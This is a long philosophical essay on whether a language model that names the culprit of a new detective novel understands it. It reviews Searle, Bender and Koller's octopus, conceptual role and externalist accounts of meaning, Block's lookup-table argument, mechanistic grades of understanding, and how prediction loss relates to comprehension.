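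Another objection is that the computer needs a body. In reply, Searle imagines taking the computer's place inside a robot with a television camera and moving limbs. Some of the symbols he receives come from the camera, and some that he passes out move the limbs, but he knows none of this and still understands nothing. He also rejects the idea that simulating a brain would be enough. He imagines a man opening and closing valves in water pipes that copy every nerve signal in a Chinese speaker's brain, and argues that neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese. In his view, simulating understanding doesn't produce it, just as simulating a rainstorm on a computer doesn't make anyone wet. He thinks understanding requires causal powers that the brain has and other materials might share, but he says little about what gives the brain these powers beyond its biology and chemistry.

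No test result could count against Searle's argument, since the man in the room gets every answer right by assumption. Finding a detailed record of the plot inside a model wouldn't count against it either, because Searle thinks that even copying all the brain's signals would not produce understanding. He admits that we would naturally credit a robot with a mind if it behaved like us, but thinks we should stop once we learned that it was running a program. His argument also doesn't help predict whether a particular model will lose track of the cups, because it is compatible with a model that fails every new mystery and with one that solves them all.

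### The octopus on the telegraph line

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argue in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that a computer can't learn meaning from text alone, though it might with the right training data. They call the observable side of language, such as marks on a page, its form. They define meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is something a speaker can use it to convey. To understand an expression is to get from e to i. What a speaker wants to convey is about something outside language, such as a window she wants someone to open, so a learner who sees only text sees e but never i.

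Their thought experiment has two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and exchanging messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is excellent at finding statistical patterns and learns to predict B's replies very accurately. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A itself. It may get away with this during small talk, which A and B exchange mostly for company.

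Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends B detailed instructions for building one, and asks how it went. The octopus doesn't know what "rope" and "coconut" refer to, so it couldn't follow the instructions even if it had the materials. It notices that the message resembles earlier ones to which B replied "Cool idea, great job!", so it sends the same reply. A may be satisfied, but Bender and Koller say she supplies all the meaning herself.

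Finally, a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. Praise won't help her now, because she needs someone who can connect the words to actual sticks and an actual bear and work out what to do. Bender and Koller say the octopus would fail. Replies with no understanding behind them can satisfy a listener, as the catapult example shows, but the bear example is meant to show that they eventually fail.

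The octopus is supposed to predict B's replies with great accuracy, yet it can't produce what B would say about the bear. If its accuracy extends to new emergencies, it would send whatever advice B would have sent. If its accuracy covers only familiar chat, the example leaves open what a better predictor could do. Bender and Koller reply that people always have new things to say, so an octopus without meaning would have to memorise infinitely many replies. But it could instead have learnt something general from the patterns, as any network that predicts new text well must have done. The example was supposed to settle whether this could include learning what sticks are good for, but it doesn't.

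They also cite research on children. In one study, Dutch-speaking children who chose to watch German television didn't learn German from it. Other experiments suggest that toddlers learn words best when an adult is attending to the same object. This is good evidence about how children learn, but weaker evidence about a network that trains on far more language than any child hears.

### What the octopus argument predicts

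Unlike Searle, Bender and Koller predict that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test of its behaviour. They asked GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in 2019, how to fend off a bear, and it suggested punching the bear with a stick and running to the store. They also had it complete "Three plus five equals" five times, and it never gave eight. They wrote that the sum was probably beyond any pure language model.

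That forecast did badly. Within two years, *Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) cited language models that solved complex quantitative problems. But it is hard to say how much this counts against the wider argument, because Bender and Koller allow several exceptions. For example, collections of computer code often include tests that pair a program's input with its correct output. Bender and Koller accept that a learner equipped to recognise these tests would have partial grounding, so a text collection that contains them may not be pure form.

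Bender and Koller's comments on translation show another way to defend their view. Some systems learn to translate from separate collections of text in two languages, without seeing any translations. Bender and Koller say that if these systems became as accurate as those trained on translated pairs, this would seem to contradict their view. But they suggest it might instead show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding.

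If a model trained only on text kept naming the right culprit in new detective novels, a critic could likewise conclude that naming culprits doesn't require meaning. The critic's view stays testable only if the critic says in advance which tasks do require meaning, as Bender and Koller did with the bear and the sum. A single correct name would be weak evidence against their view, since the model might have used a shortcut.

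### Meaning as a place among other concepts

Piantadosi and Hill object that the octopus argument assumes words get their meaning from the things they refer to, but many meaningful terms refer to nothing. There is no king of San Francisco, but people can still reason that if there were, he would live in the Presidio. Even the meaning of "postage stamp" isn't tied to the stamps anyone has seen. A country could issue glass stamps, microscopic stamps or stamps that exist only online, and people would recognise them as stamps because they buy them and attach them to letters to get the letters delivered.

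According to conceptual role theory, the meaning of a concept lies largely in its relations to other concepts, such as payment, letter and delivery. A model can learn about these relations from text because the people who wrote it had the concepts. Piantadosi and Hill compare this with working out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon. Like Sutskever, they call text a projection of something richer, in their case the patterns of human thought.

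They accept that the octopus lacks part of the concept of a coconut, including what one looks like, and they expect senses and the ability to act to make a model's concepts richer. They treat reference as one part of a concept's role, important for some words and not for others. People used the word "water" meaningfully before they knew its chemical composition, and discovering it added to a concept they already had.

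Piantadosi and Hill also argue that we can't tell what a model means from its training data or training task, and that we have to examine how its internal states relate to each other. This argument counts against the claim that a system can't mean anything because it only predicts words. It also limits what we can conclude when a model names the right culprit, because the model may have done so without the relevant concepts of motive, opportunity and deceit.

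A weakness of the theory is that the same relations between concepts can fit different things. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a planet exactly like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers has a different chemical composition. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on both planets would have drawn the same conclusions from "this is water", but they would have been talking about different liquids. Something besides these relations has to determine which liquid the word refers to.

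### Borrowed reference

According to externalism, a school of philosophy, a word's history links it to the thing it refers to. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) apply this idea to language models. They accept that meaning requires reference but deny that a speaker needs any contact with the thing referred to.

Their example is Luke, who has read only one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. It says that Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete, but it was Kurt Gödel who proved this. If Luke texts the sentence to a friend, he has said something false about Peano. His one substantive belief about Peano is true of Gödel instead, but the name still refers to Peano when Luke uses it, because he picked it up from people whose use of it traces back to Peano. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, they wouldn't have said anything about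 anyone. Like Luke, people who can't tell an elm from a beech still refer to elms when they say "elm", partly because they defer to those who can.

So a model trains on words that already have a history of referring to things, whereas the octopus argument assumes it trains on bare shapes. Mandelkern and Linzen think this history might be enough for the model's words to refer too, but they leave open whether a model belongs to the community of speakers in the way Luke does. It may also need at least an implicit intention to use words as the community uses them. They end with Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen for contact. If he learnt to use the screen fluently, most people would accept that he could write about Peano.

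Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, reach a similar conclusion about a model's internal states, which are vectors, or lists of numbers. They distinguish five things that people call grounding and argue that the important one here is referential grounding, a connection between an internal state and the thing it stands for. They think some models have the causal and historical connections this requires, even without images or a body, especially models that developers have trained further on people's judgements of their output. They explicitly do not claim that these models understand anything.

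*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) questions what referential grounding achieves if it isn't evidence of understanding. Grounding does answer one objection, since a model's answer can't be dismissed as unconnected to the world if its words can refer. But referring takes too little knowledge to show much more than that. Luke refers to Peano while knowing almost nothing about him, and a model could refer to arsenic while losing track of who drank it.

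The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents conceptual role and inherited reference as two of the three main answers to the sceptics. The third is Ellie Pavlick's 2023 proposal to study models' internal representations instead of relying on thought experiments alone. The survey also cites a 2022 poll in which about half of the researchers in language processing agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

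### Images and actions

Developers now train many models on images as well as text. They also let models act during training, for instance by running the code a model writes and rewarding the model when the code works. Bender and Koller define a language model as a system trained only to predict strings, so their argument doesn't cover these models. They agree that photographs and records of interaction can help a system learn meaning, to the extent that such data reveal what speakers wanted to convey. If one of these models names the culprit, the octopus argument doesn't rule out that it understood the book, and the result isn't evidence for or against the argument. Testing the argument would require a model trained on text alone.

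Searle would say that adding images doesn't help, since the camera only gives the man in the robot more symbols. Coelho Mollo and Millière also think adding images is neither necessary nor sufficient, but their reason is that a text-only model can already have the right connections to the world, while a model trained on pictures might still lack them.

### "The doctor lied" and "poison"

Fiction complicates the demand for grounding. Suppose a new novel contains the sentence "The doctor lied." No reader has seen this doctor, because he doesn't exist. Bender and Koller can allow for this, because on their definition a speaker may want to convey something about a purely hypothetical world in her mind. But a human reader has to learn about that world from the text, just as a model does.

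Suppose the doctor claims to have left the house at nine, and the cook later mentions that she took him his coat at ten. To see that he lied, a reader has to compare the two statements, decide which to believe and recognise that he knew when he left. Looking at real doctors wouldn't help. Mandelkern and Linzen don't discuss fictional names, but their account extends naturally to this case. A model picks up the doctor's name from the novel as any other reader does, much as Luke picked up "Peano". The difference is that the history of this name leads back to an author who invented the doctor.

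The words "doctor" and "lied" are different, because they mean the same thing in the novel as they do elsewhere. If storytelling is pretending to report fact, as Lewis proposed, readers need to know what the report would mean if it were real. Lying means saying something the speaker believes is false in order to deceive. People constantly write about how beliefs, words and aims relate in this way, so a model could plausibly learn what lying is from text.

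"Poison" refers to real substances, but most readers of detective novels understand the word even though they have never knowingly seen arsenic and couldn't tell it from sugar. They rely on chemists to identify it, as Putnam's speakers rely on tree experts. To follow the plot, they need to know that a small dose can kill, that someone can hide it in tea and that it may take hours to work. All of this is easy to find in print.

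Text is more likely to fall short on physical details that writers don't bother to explain. Mara's brother "turned the tray round", and readers who have handled trays know that half a turn moves the chipped cup from his side to hers, while a full turn would bring it back to him. One could rewrite the story so that he turns the tray in a complete circle, then ask a text-only model who drinks from the chipped cup. Repeated failures on questions like this would support the coconut catapult argument. If models kept succeeding on new examples, a critic who had agreed beforehand that the task required meaning would have to weaken their claim.

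### Grasping as an experience

A person can believe something without grasping it. Bourget (2015), in *The Role of Consciousness in Grasping and Understanding*, describes Jane, who had smoked for more than fifteen years and was fully informed of the dangers. She quit only when a colleague who smoked developed lung cancer. She already believed that smoking was bad for her, but now she grasped it. Similarly, someone who knows that the Sun has about 1,300,000 times the volume of the Earth may grasp this better by picturing a basketball next to an apple seed.

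One explanation is that grasping a claim means being able to draw the right conclusions from it and act on them. Bourget rejects this because every claim has infinitely many consequences, and a finite brain can draw only finitely many. If grasp were measured by the proportion of consequences a person could draw, nobody would grasp anything, and if it were measured by what a perfect reasoner could draw, everybody would grasp everything they could think. He also gives examples where the ability to draw conclusions doesn't seem to be enough. He can infer from the Sun's volume in cubic kilometres that it is bigger than his house, but he doesn't feel that he grasps how big it is. Someone who has never seen colour might draw more correct conclusions about red than most people who have. Bourget argues that grasping is better explained as a kind of conscious experience.

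His article is about people. It applies to a model that reads novels only if understanding a book requires grasping in this sense and the model has no such experiences. Hinton would dispute the second condition, since he thinks language models can have subjective experiences.

The first is doubtful too. A reader who has never seen colour can follow a mystery in which a red scarf gives the murderer away. The infinity of consequences is also less of a problem for a novel, because an examiner can choose a limited set of questions that matter to the plot and count how many a reader can answer. Some philosophers whom Bourget criticises define grasping in terms of abilities that could be tested this way. Stephen Grimm, for example, links it to the ability to anticipate how things would have gone if part of a situation had been different. A model could show this ability by answering counterfactual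 questions about Mara's tray.

If grasping is an experience, however, a model can't show that it grasps stories by naming the right culprit, however often it does so. Bourget thinks that grasping something usually helps people reason and act, so repeated failures might suggest that the model doesn't grasp the story. But his example of the Sun is meant to show that someone can draw the right conclusions without grasping them. Evidence about whether the model is conscious would be relevant, but naming the murderer isn't evidence of that. The same standard might also exclude some human readers, such as the examiner who works out Mara's poisoning without having the experience of grasping it, although most people would say that she understood the story.

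## Views on which correct prediction is evidence but not enough

Someone can reject both Searle's claim that running a program never produces understanding and Sutskever's claim that very accurate prediction requires it. On this view, naming the right culprit is evidence that a model understood the book, but not enough to show it. Some philosophers think it also matters how the model arrived at the name. Others think it matters what else the model can do, such as explain the crime or say how things could have gone differently.

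### A machine that looks up every reply

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued that good answers are never enough to make something intelligent, by which he meant capable of thought or reason. He was attacking a definition inspired by the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. According to the definition, anything that can reply sensibly to whatever the judge types is intelligent.

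Suppose the test lasts an hour. People can type only so much in that time, so the number of possible conversations is enormous but finite. Programmers store every conversation in which the second party's replies are sensible. When the judge types a remark, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its next line. After the judge's second remark, it looks for conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on. The machine always has a sensible reply, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster".

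A similar machine could name the culprit in detective novels. Its programmers would store the text of every possible novel up to the last page, with the culprit's name beside each. When an author later published a new mystery, the machine would find the matching text and print "the gardener", without keeping track of any character's movements. If such a machine is possible even in principle, something can predict the end of a new book without understanding it. The claim that such prediction requires understanding could then be defended only by insisting that no book is new to the machine, because it already contains every book that anyone could write.

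Block argues that the machine is unintelligent because it only matches and copies. He rejects the objection that it contains understanding because its programmers put it there, since it would be just as unintelligent if its list had come into existence by a cosmic accident. He also argues that his view fits the ordinary meaning of "intelligent". A man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other seems brilliant until people learn his method.

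### Why no real model is a table

Block considers the objection that his machine would be too big. The psychologist George Miller had estimated that English has about 10^30 grammatical sentences of twenty words. If 10^15 of them make sense, a figure Block calls arbitrary, an hour's conversation of a hundred sentences could go 10^1500 ways, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. He answers that the size doesn't matter, because a single imaginable counterexample is enough to refute a definition.

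It does matter when the question is what an actual language model is doing. A network can't store even every sequence of ten tokens, and for 100 tokens, which is about a paragraph, a vocabulary of 50,000 gives this many possible continuations:

50,000^100 = 5^100 × 10^400 ≈ 10^470

Most possible continuations are gibberish, but even if only ten tokens were reasonable at each of 100 steps, a single opening would have 10^100 reasonable continuations. A model with a trillion adjustable numbers could store only 10^12 of them, even if each number could somehow hold a whole continuation. A table for novels would also need a separate set of entries for every text that could come before.

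A model that handles new prose well therefore can't be relying on a complete table. It can still have memorised particular passages, and a network can work like a table if its subject is small enough. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes a small network that Nanda and colleagues trained to add numbers from 0 to 112 on a loop, the way hours add on a clock. There are only 12,769 such sums. The network first memorised the ones in its training data and failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it began to get nearly all the others right because it had learnt a method.

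### Generalising without understanding

A program can respond to sentences it has never been given and still understand nothing. Block's example is a program of about two hundred lines that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s to imitate a psychiatrist. It looks for key words and ranks them. If someone types "My father is afraid of everybody", it finds "father" and may respond with a question about what else comes to mind when they think of their father. It could give the same reply to a sentence about fathers that nobody had typed before. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

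Block also imagines a computer that calculates the path of every particle in a person's body to work out which keys she would press in reply to a message. It needs no table, and the same equations work for a conversation of any length. He thinks it probably isn't intelligent either, since it is calculating trajectories and not thinking about the conversation, but he admits he hasn't fully argued for this. The example is much less convincing than Weizenbaum's program, because every step of the person's thinking has a counterpart in the calculation, and anyone who accepts the systems reply to Searle will say that the whole system thinks.

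A model could likewise learn a general rule about which characters tend to be guilty and apply it to new mysteries without following their plots. So ruling out a lookup table isn't enough, and we also need some idea of what the right kind of processing is. Block says only that it must have a certain "richness", which perhaps involves abstract principles of learning and problem-solving, and that he wishes he could say more.

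### Three grades of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz draw on mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a trained network. They start from the idea, common among philosophers, that understanding something means grasping how its parts are connected. They distinguish three grades of understanding, each based on a different kind of internal organisation.

The lowest grade is conceptual understanding, which connects different descriptions of the same thing. A model has this understanding when it forms a feature, a direction in the space of its internal states that stands for, say, a particular bridge. The feature should respond to the bridge however the text describes it and respond strongly to little else. It should also affect what the model writes, as Templeton and colleagues showed for a Golden Gate Bridge feature in one of Anthropic's Claude models. Similarly, a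 reader of novels recognises a poisoning whether the author mentions arsenic, a bitter taste or something slipped into the tea. A reader with only conceptual understanding would know that Mara's story was about poison but not who drank it.

State-of-the-world understanding connects concepts through facts that could have been otherwise. Some of these facts, such as Marie Curie having been a physicist, are fixed during training. Others change as the model reads. Beckmann and Queloz give the example of Othello-GPT, a small model trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. It keeps an internal record of the discs on the board and uses that record to choose legal moves. For a reader of Mara's story, the fixed facts include that poison can kill, and the changing ones include which cup is in front of whom. A record of the changing facts is close to what psychologists call a situation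 model.

Beckmann and Queloz warn against reading too much into the Othello result, because the board has only 64 squares, each in one of three states. A novel has no fixed list of things to track, so its reader has to decide which details to remember, and some of what the characters say is false. Philosophers usually require understanding to rest on facts. For a novel, these have to be facts in the story, even when they are false in the real world, as with Holmes's snake.

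At the highest grade, principled understanding, a model finds a rule that connects many separate facts. The network that learnt to add on a loop did this by turning numbers into angles and adding the angles, which gives the right answer for every sum. Similarly, a reader can explain everything odd in Mara's story with one hypothesis, that she poisoned the chipped cup and meant it for her brother. This would explain why she placed the cup so carefully and why she died after he turned the tray.

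But the network found its rule during training, and that rule covers a whole class of problems, while the solution of a mystery covers one book. Beckmann and Queloz use "crystallised" for understanding that a model acquires in training and "fluid" for the ability to find a new principle when it meets a new problem. The reader of a mystery needs both. They need general knowledge, such as why people lie, and they need to find an explanation that fits the clues in that book.

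Beckmann and Queloz thought language models were weak at fluid intelligence, mainly because they did badly on the ARC puzzles, in which the solver works out a rule from a few coloured grids. That evidence is out of date, because newer models do much better on the original puzzles. But the puzzles have no characters who lie or hide their motives, so a high score doesn't show that a model can work out a new plot.

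### Understanding as what a reader can do

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle thought it was a mistake to look for hidden causes of intelligent behaviour. He argued in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that when we call a glass brittle, we are saying that it breaks easily, not naming something inside it that makes it break. Block quotes and disagrees with Ryle's claim that when we judge whether a performance is intelligent, we are asking about "capacities, skills, habits, liabilities and bents". On Ryle's view, saying that someone understands a story means that she can do certain things with it. Ludwig Wittgenstein's description of understanding as "seeing connections", which Beckmann and Queloz use to support their account, fits this view equally well, because we can find out whether a reader sees the connection between the tray and the death by asking her to explain it.

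Alison Hills gives a list of the relevant abilities in *Understanding Why* (2016). She thinks that someone who understands why a thing happened has a correct belief about the reason and also has the relationship between the two "under your control". Applied to Mara's story, her list looks like this:

| Ability | Example |
|---|---|
| Follow someone else's explanation | See what a friend means by saying that Mara fell into her own trap |
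| Explain it in one's own words | Say that Mara poisoned one cup and her brother switched them |
| Infer the result from the reason | Conclude from the poison and the turned tray that Mara will probably die |
| Do the same in a similar case | Conclude that a man who poisons one of two glasses of wine is in danger if a waiter swaps them |
| Find the reason from the result | Work out from Mara's death that she drank from the chipped cup |
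| Do the same in a similar case | Suspect, on hearing that the man with the wine has died, that someone swapped the glasses |

One can also require that a reader be able to say what would have happened if the brother had left the tray alone, and to correct mistakes. For example, a reader who is told that the brother drank the poison should be able to say which sentence makes that unlikely.

Predicting an ending uses only one or two of these abilities. To work out what will happen to Mara, a reader infers a result from the reasons for it, and to work out who committed a murder, a reader infers the reason from the result. Someone who learns from a friend that Mara was killed by her own poison knows why she died, but might lack some of the abilities on Hills's list. For example, they might be unable to say what difference the tray made. A model that had memorised a plot summary could be in the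 same position.

On this account, understanding comes in degrees, because a reader can have some of the abilities but not others, or use them reliably only in simple plots. Sutskever also thinks it comes in degrees, but he ties it to prediction loss, which can improve without any gain in the abilities Hills lists.

### Treating the model as a believer

Hills's account requires the reader to have beliefs about the plot, and a sceptic may deny that a language model believes anything. In *True Believers* (1981), the philosopher Daniel Dennett contrasts two ideas of belief. Having a belief could be like having a virus, which is a matter of fact about what is inside a person, or like having style or talent, which depends more on how other people interpret what she does. Dennett takes a compromise view, that people really do have beliefs but that one can detect them only by a particular method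 of prediction.

Dennett calls this method the intentional stance. It means assuming that a system has beliefs and desires, and predicting that it will do whatever would be rational given those. The alternatives are the physical stance, which means predicting from the laws of physics, and the design stance, which means predicting from what the thing was built to do. Suppose someone overhears a woman on the telephone asking her husband to bring home a bottle of wine, and predicts that he will arrive with one. A Martian who could calculate the movement of every particle might make the same prediction, but only after immense work. According to the passage in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*, a Martian without the idea of belief would find the human's success "marvelous and inexplicable", because it would have missed a real pattern in what people do.

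The intentional stance is justified only where it predicts better than the alternatives. It can seem to attribute beliefs too freely. In *Dennett's Ark*, a review of Dennett's work in the London Review of Books, the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird notes that Dennett sometimes applies the stance even to a thermostat. But an engineer who knows how a thermostat works can predict its behavior no better by supposing that it believes the room is cold.

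We can make the same comparison for a model that has read about Mara. If we assume it believes the brother switched the cups while Mara was out of the room, we can predict that it will say she didn't know about the switch, that she would have refused the tea if she had known, and that the brother would have died if he had done nothing. If the model gives all three answers, we have predicted them from one assumed belief. But if a rival hypothesis, such as that the model blames whichever character is still alive, predicts its answers just as well, there is no reason to say that it has beliefs about the cups.

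### Every ability, but a strange mechanism

A model might show all of Hills's abilities on one new mystery after another, yet researchers might find nothing in its internal states that resembles a detective's reasoning. Beckmann and Queloz describe a real example from arithmetic, in which a Claude model added 36 and 59 by running several processes at once. One estimated that the total was around 92, while others worked out that it ended in 95 and that its last digit was 5. A model might handle a plot in the same way, with one process tracking the cups, another tracking who had been alone with the tea, and the answer coming from all of them combined.

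Anyone who defines understanding by abilities will say that this model understands. Block could agree, even though he thinks the mechanism matters. He imagines that we meet Martians, trade with them and enjoy their films, and then learn that their minds work very differently from ours. He says it would be "crude human chauvinism" to conclude that they weren't intelligent. He rules out at least one kind of processing, but he doesn't require a mind to work like a human brain.

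Beckmann and Queloz are more worried. They argue that people try to explain as much as possible with a few principles, and that this is a large part of why we trust someone who understands a subject. A model that relies on many separate tricks deserves less trust, in their view, even if it has answered every question correctly so far, because none of the tricks may cover the next one. But if the model failed that question, it would not have had every ability after all, and further questions could reveal this without anyone looking inside the model.

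The two accounts therefore clearly conflict only over a system that keeps answering well however long it is questioned, but whose mechanism contains nothing that amounts to understanding. Block's table is the obvious candidate. Someone who thinks abilities are enough has to say that the table understands, or add a condition that rules it out. Dennett, responding to an early version of Block's paper in 1978, proposed such a condition: sensible replies show intelligence only if the system avoids a combinatorial explosion, in which the work grows exponentially with the length of the conversation.

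Block answers that this concedes his point, because the condition concerns what happens inside the system. He also finds the condition ambiguous: if the system only has to put off the explosion for long enough, some version of his machine might qualify, and if it has to avoid the explosion altogether, human beings might not. These are good objections to a definition, but they matter less for judging a real language model, which is far too small to contain the table.

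### A good record used only in places

A model might keep an accurate record of the plot but not always use it. This seems to have happened in Othello-GPT. Its moves depended less on its record of the board towards the end of a game, and Nanda and colleagues suggested that simpler rules were good enough once few squares remained. Beckmann and Queloz describe models with a circuit (a small group of components that work together) that can detect whether an argument is logically valid. Other processes, which respond to whether the premises sound plausible, can outweigh this circuit. The models are then less likely to accept a valid argument about apples being "institutions" than one about apples being fruit.

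A model reading a mystery might similarly record where everyone was at nine o'clock, answer questions about it correctly, and then name the butler because butlers are familiar culprits. It would have state-of-the-world understanding of the plot but wouldn't have used it to identify the culprit. Beckmann and Queloz therefore ask which mechanisms a model uses for a given task, instead of giving the whole model one grade. They compare a model's output to the verdict of a huge committee whose members vary greatly in expertise and rarely consult each other.

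On the abilities account, this model has some of the abilities and seems to lack another. But people also fail to use abilities they have. A tired reader may give the wrong name and take it back as soon as someone mentions the alibi. If the model also corrects itself when asked to compare its answer with the characters' movements, it is fair to say that it had the ability to solve the mystery but failed to use it the first time. If it keeps naming the butler, its record of the plot isn't helping it with that question.

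The same mixture of mechanisms can produce a right answer for the wrong reason. If the butler is guilty, the evidence in the story and a habit of blaming butlers both lead to his name, so a correct answer doesn't show which one produced it. A better test is a story in which they lead to different answers. In most stories about a poisoned sister and a surviving brother, the brother prepared the poison, so a model relying on what is usual would name him in Mara's story. A model that used the detail of who set down the chipped cup would name Mara instead.

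This case favours an account of understanding that includes mechanisms. A test of abilities alone would show that the model was right about some stories and wrong about others, and a tester might attribute this to chance. The competition between two processes explains the pattern, and knowing about it helps predict which stories the model will get wrong.

### What to ask for besides the right ending

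Someone who thinks understanding consists of abilities should question the model after it names the culprit. If there are eight suspects and the examiner adds ten yes-or-no questions about the plot, a model guessing independently would name the culprit and answer all ten questions correctly with probability 1/8 × 1/1024, or about one in 8,000. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation for a perfect score, but the questions might be answerable without the book, so the examiner should also put them to a model that hasn't read it. Some questions should contain a false assumption, such as "How did the brother survive drinking from the chipped cup?" Others should change the story, for example by having Mara set the tray down with the chipped cup on her own side, and ask who is in danger now.

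Someone who thinks the mechanism matters will want to know what happened inside the model before it gave the name. Researchers would look for a record of who had which cup and check that it changes when the brother turns the tray. Because a model can contain information that it doesn't use, they would then alter the record without changing the text, to see whether the model's answer changes to match. This requires access to the model's internal states, which developers of leading commercial models rarely give to outsiders, whereas anyone with a new detective novel can ask a chatbot about the plot.

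## How much of the prediction score depends on the plot

Loss is an average over all the tokens in a text, so a model with a very low loss may still be guessing at the culprit. This is more likely when few words depend on the solution and when following the plot does little to help predict the rest.

### One name among 130,000 tokens

Suppose a detective novel has 130,000 tokens and eight suspects, and the detective names the culprit once, with a single token. A reader who gives each suspect equal probability has a loss of 3 bits on that token. One who has solved the case and gives the right name a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.15 bits. Solving the case therefore lowers the loss by about 2.85 bits, or about 0.00002 bits per token averaged over the book.

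If the average loss is about 3 bits per token, the total loss for the book is 390,000 bits, and solving the mystery lowers the average from 3 to 2.99998. Another model might learn nothing about the plot but reduce its loss by a thousandth of a bit per token, perhaps by predicting the author's punctuation better. That would lower the total by 130 bits, as much as solving 45 such mysteries.

### What a low loss guarantees

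The same point holds generally. At each place in a text, one can compare the model's probabilities, q, with the best possible ones, p, which are those of someone who knew every regularity in how such texts come about. The excess at that place is the number of extra bits that the model pays on average for using q instead of p:

e = Σ p(x) log₂ (p(x) / q(x))

The sum runs over every token x that could come next. The excess is never negative, because no other probabilities predict better on average than the true ones.

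Now take some kind of place that a reader can recognise from the preceding text, such as the point where the detective is about to name the culprit. Let f be the fraction of all places that are of this kind, e₁ the average excess there, and e₂ the average excess everywhere else. The average excess over the whole text, ε, is then

ε = f·e₁ + (1 − f)·e₂

Since e₂ can't be less than zero, f·e₁ can't be more than ε. Dividing by f gives

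e₁ ≤ ε/f

In the worst case, a model predicts perfectly everywhere else and makes all its errors at the reveal. The table shows how much loss on the name the bound allows when the model's average excess loss is 0.01 bits, and how small that excess would have to be to guarantee that the model does as well as the reader who gives the right name a probability of 0.9. It assumes that the clues settle the answer, so the best possible loss on the name is zero.

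| How often the kind of place occurs | Largest possible average excess there if ε = 0.01 | ε needed to guarantee at most 0.15 bits there |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 130,000 tokens | 1,300 bits | 0.0000012 bits |
| Once in 1,000 tokens | 10 bits | 0.00015 bits |
| Once in 100 tokens | 1 bit | 0.0015 bits |
| Once in 10 tokens | 0.1 bits | 0.015 bits |

Blind guessing among eight suspects adds only 3 bits to the loss, so a bound of 1,300 bits doesn't guarantee anything about how well a model predicts the reveal. Ruling out even blind guessing would require ε to be below about 0.00002 bits. If only one training token in a thousand came from a detective novel, the excess loss measured across all the training text would have to be a thousand times smaller still. Nobody could check for an excess that small, because researchers have only rough estimates of the best possible loss on real prose.

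A low average loss therefore can't establish that a model predicts the words that matter for the plot nearly as well as possible. Anyone who argues that prediction shows understanding has to show this separately. But the bound describes the worst case, and a real model may do much better at the reveal than the bound guarantees.

### Many small savings

Defenders can still use the compression argument that a model saves bits throughout the book, not just at the culprit's name, by keeping track of who is dead and who has read a letter. If following the plot matters at one token in a hundred and saves half a bit each time, it saves 650 bits over the novel, more than 200 times what the reader saves on the name.

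Training can also respond to reductions in loss too small to notice in the average, because it adjusts the model using the loss on each token. A wrong guess at a culprit adds as many bits to the loss as an equally bad guess at any other word. A method that solved all of ten thousand detective novels would reduce the total loss by about 28,500 bits. Whether a network would find such a method depends on how hard it is to learn and what else the network could learn instead.

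This reply is more convincing for keeping track of a story than for solving a mystery. A reader could gain most of the 650 bits by remembering what the text has already stated, such as who is dead and who is in the library, without any idea who did it. A good mystery writer also tries to make the earlier chapters read naturally whoever is guilty, so a correct suspicion does little to improve prediction before the reveal. After the reveal, the model can read the name in the text. Training on prediction therefore strongly rewards building a situation model, but gives much less reward for working out what the author is hiding.

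### People are worse at predicting tokens

If loss measured comprehension, people should have a lower loss than a model that understands less than they do. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) describes a game in which 60 people guessed the next token in random passages of web text, seeing the right answer after each guess. They were right 29% of the time over 18,530 guesses, while GPT-3 was right 56% of the time on the same collection of text. Every player did worse than GPT-Neo-125M, which is more than a thousand times smaller than GPT-3. Practice didn't seem to help much. The seven people who made over 500 guesses, which took about five hours, scored between 26% and 32%.

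The game was somewhat unfair to people because tokens can be odd fragments of words, and the gap narrowed considerably when Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words. Because a single best guess also leaves out most of what a model predicts, they ran another game in which 54 people saw two tokens and said how likely each was to be the real next token. From 1,640 judgements, they estimated that people also have a higher loss than the small version of GPT-2, although part of the difference probably comes from people being bad at putting numbers on their confidence.

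GPT-2 wrote much less coherent prose than people do. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that predicting is a different task from writing, because a model has to devote some of its capacity to every cue that helps, including cues that don't affect whether a text makes sense. This supports the reply about small savings, because it means that training rewards minor cues. But it also means that a small model that loses track of what a text is about can have a lower loss than a person who follows all of it. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that the models may have predicted better than people partly because they stored more general knowledge, and that a system can predict better than people and still be poor at planning.

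### Models with lower loss usually do better

Loss looks better as a measure when it is used to compare models. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) compares models' scores on standard tests with the number of bits per character they need to compress a text, a form of prediction loss. A correlation of −1 would mean that scores rise in a straight line as loss falls. The correlation was −0.881 for HellaSwag (common sense), −0.951 for TriviaQA (general knowledge) and −0.890 for MMLU (questions drawn from exams and textbooks). It was between −0.9 and −1 for each of the coding tests.

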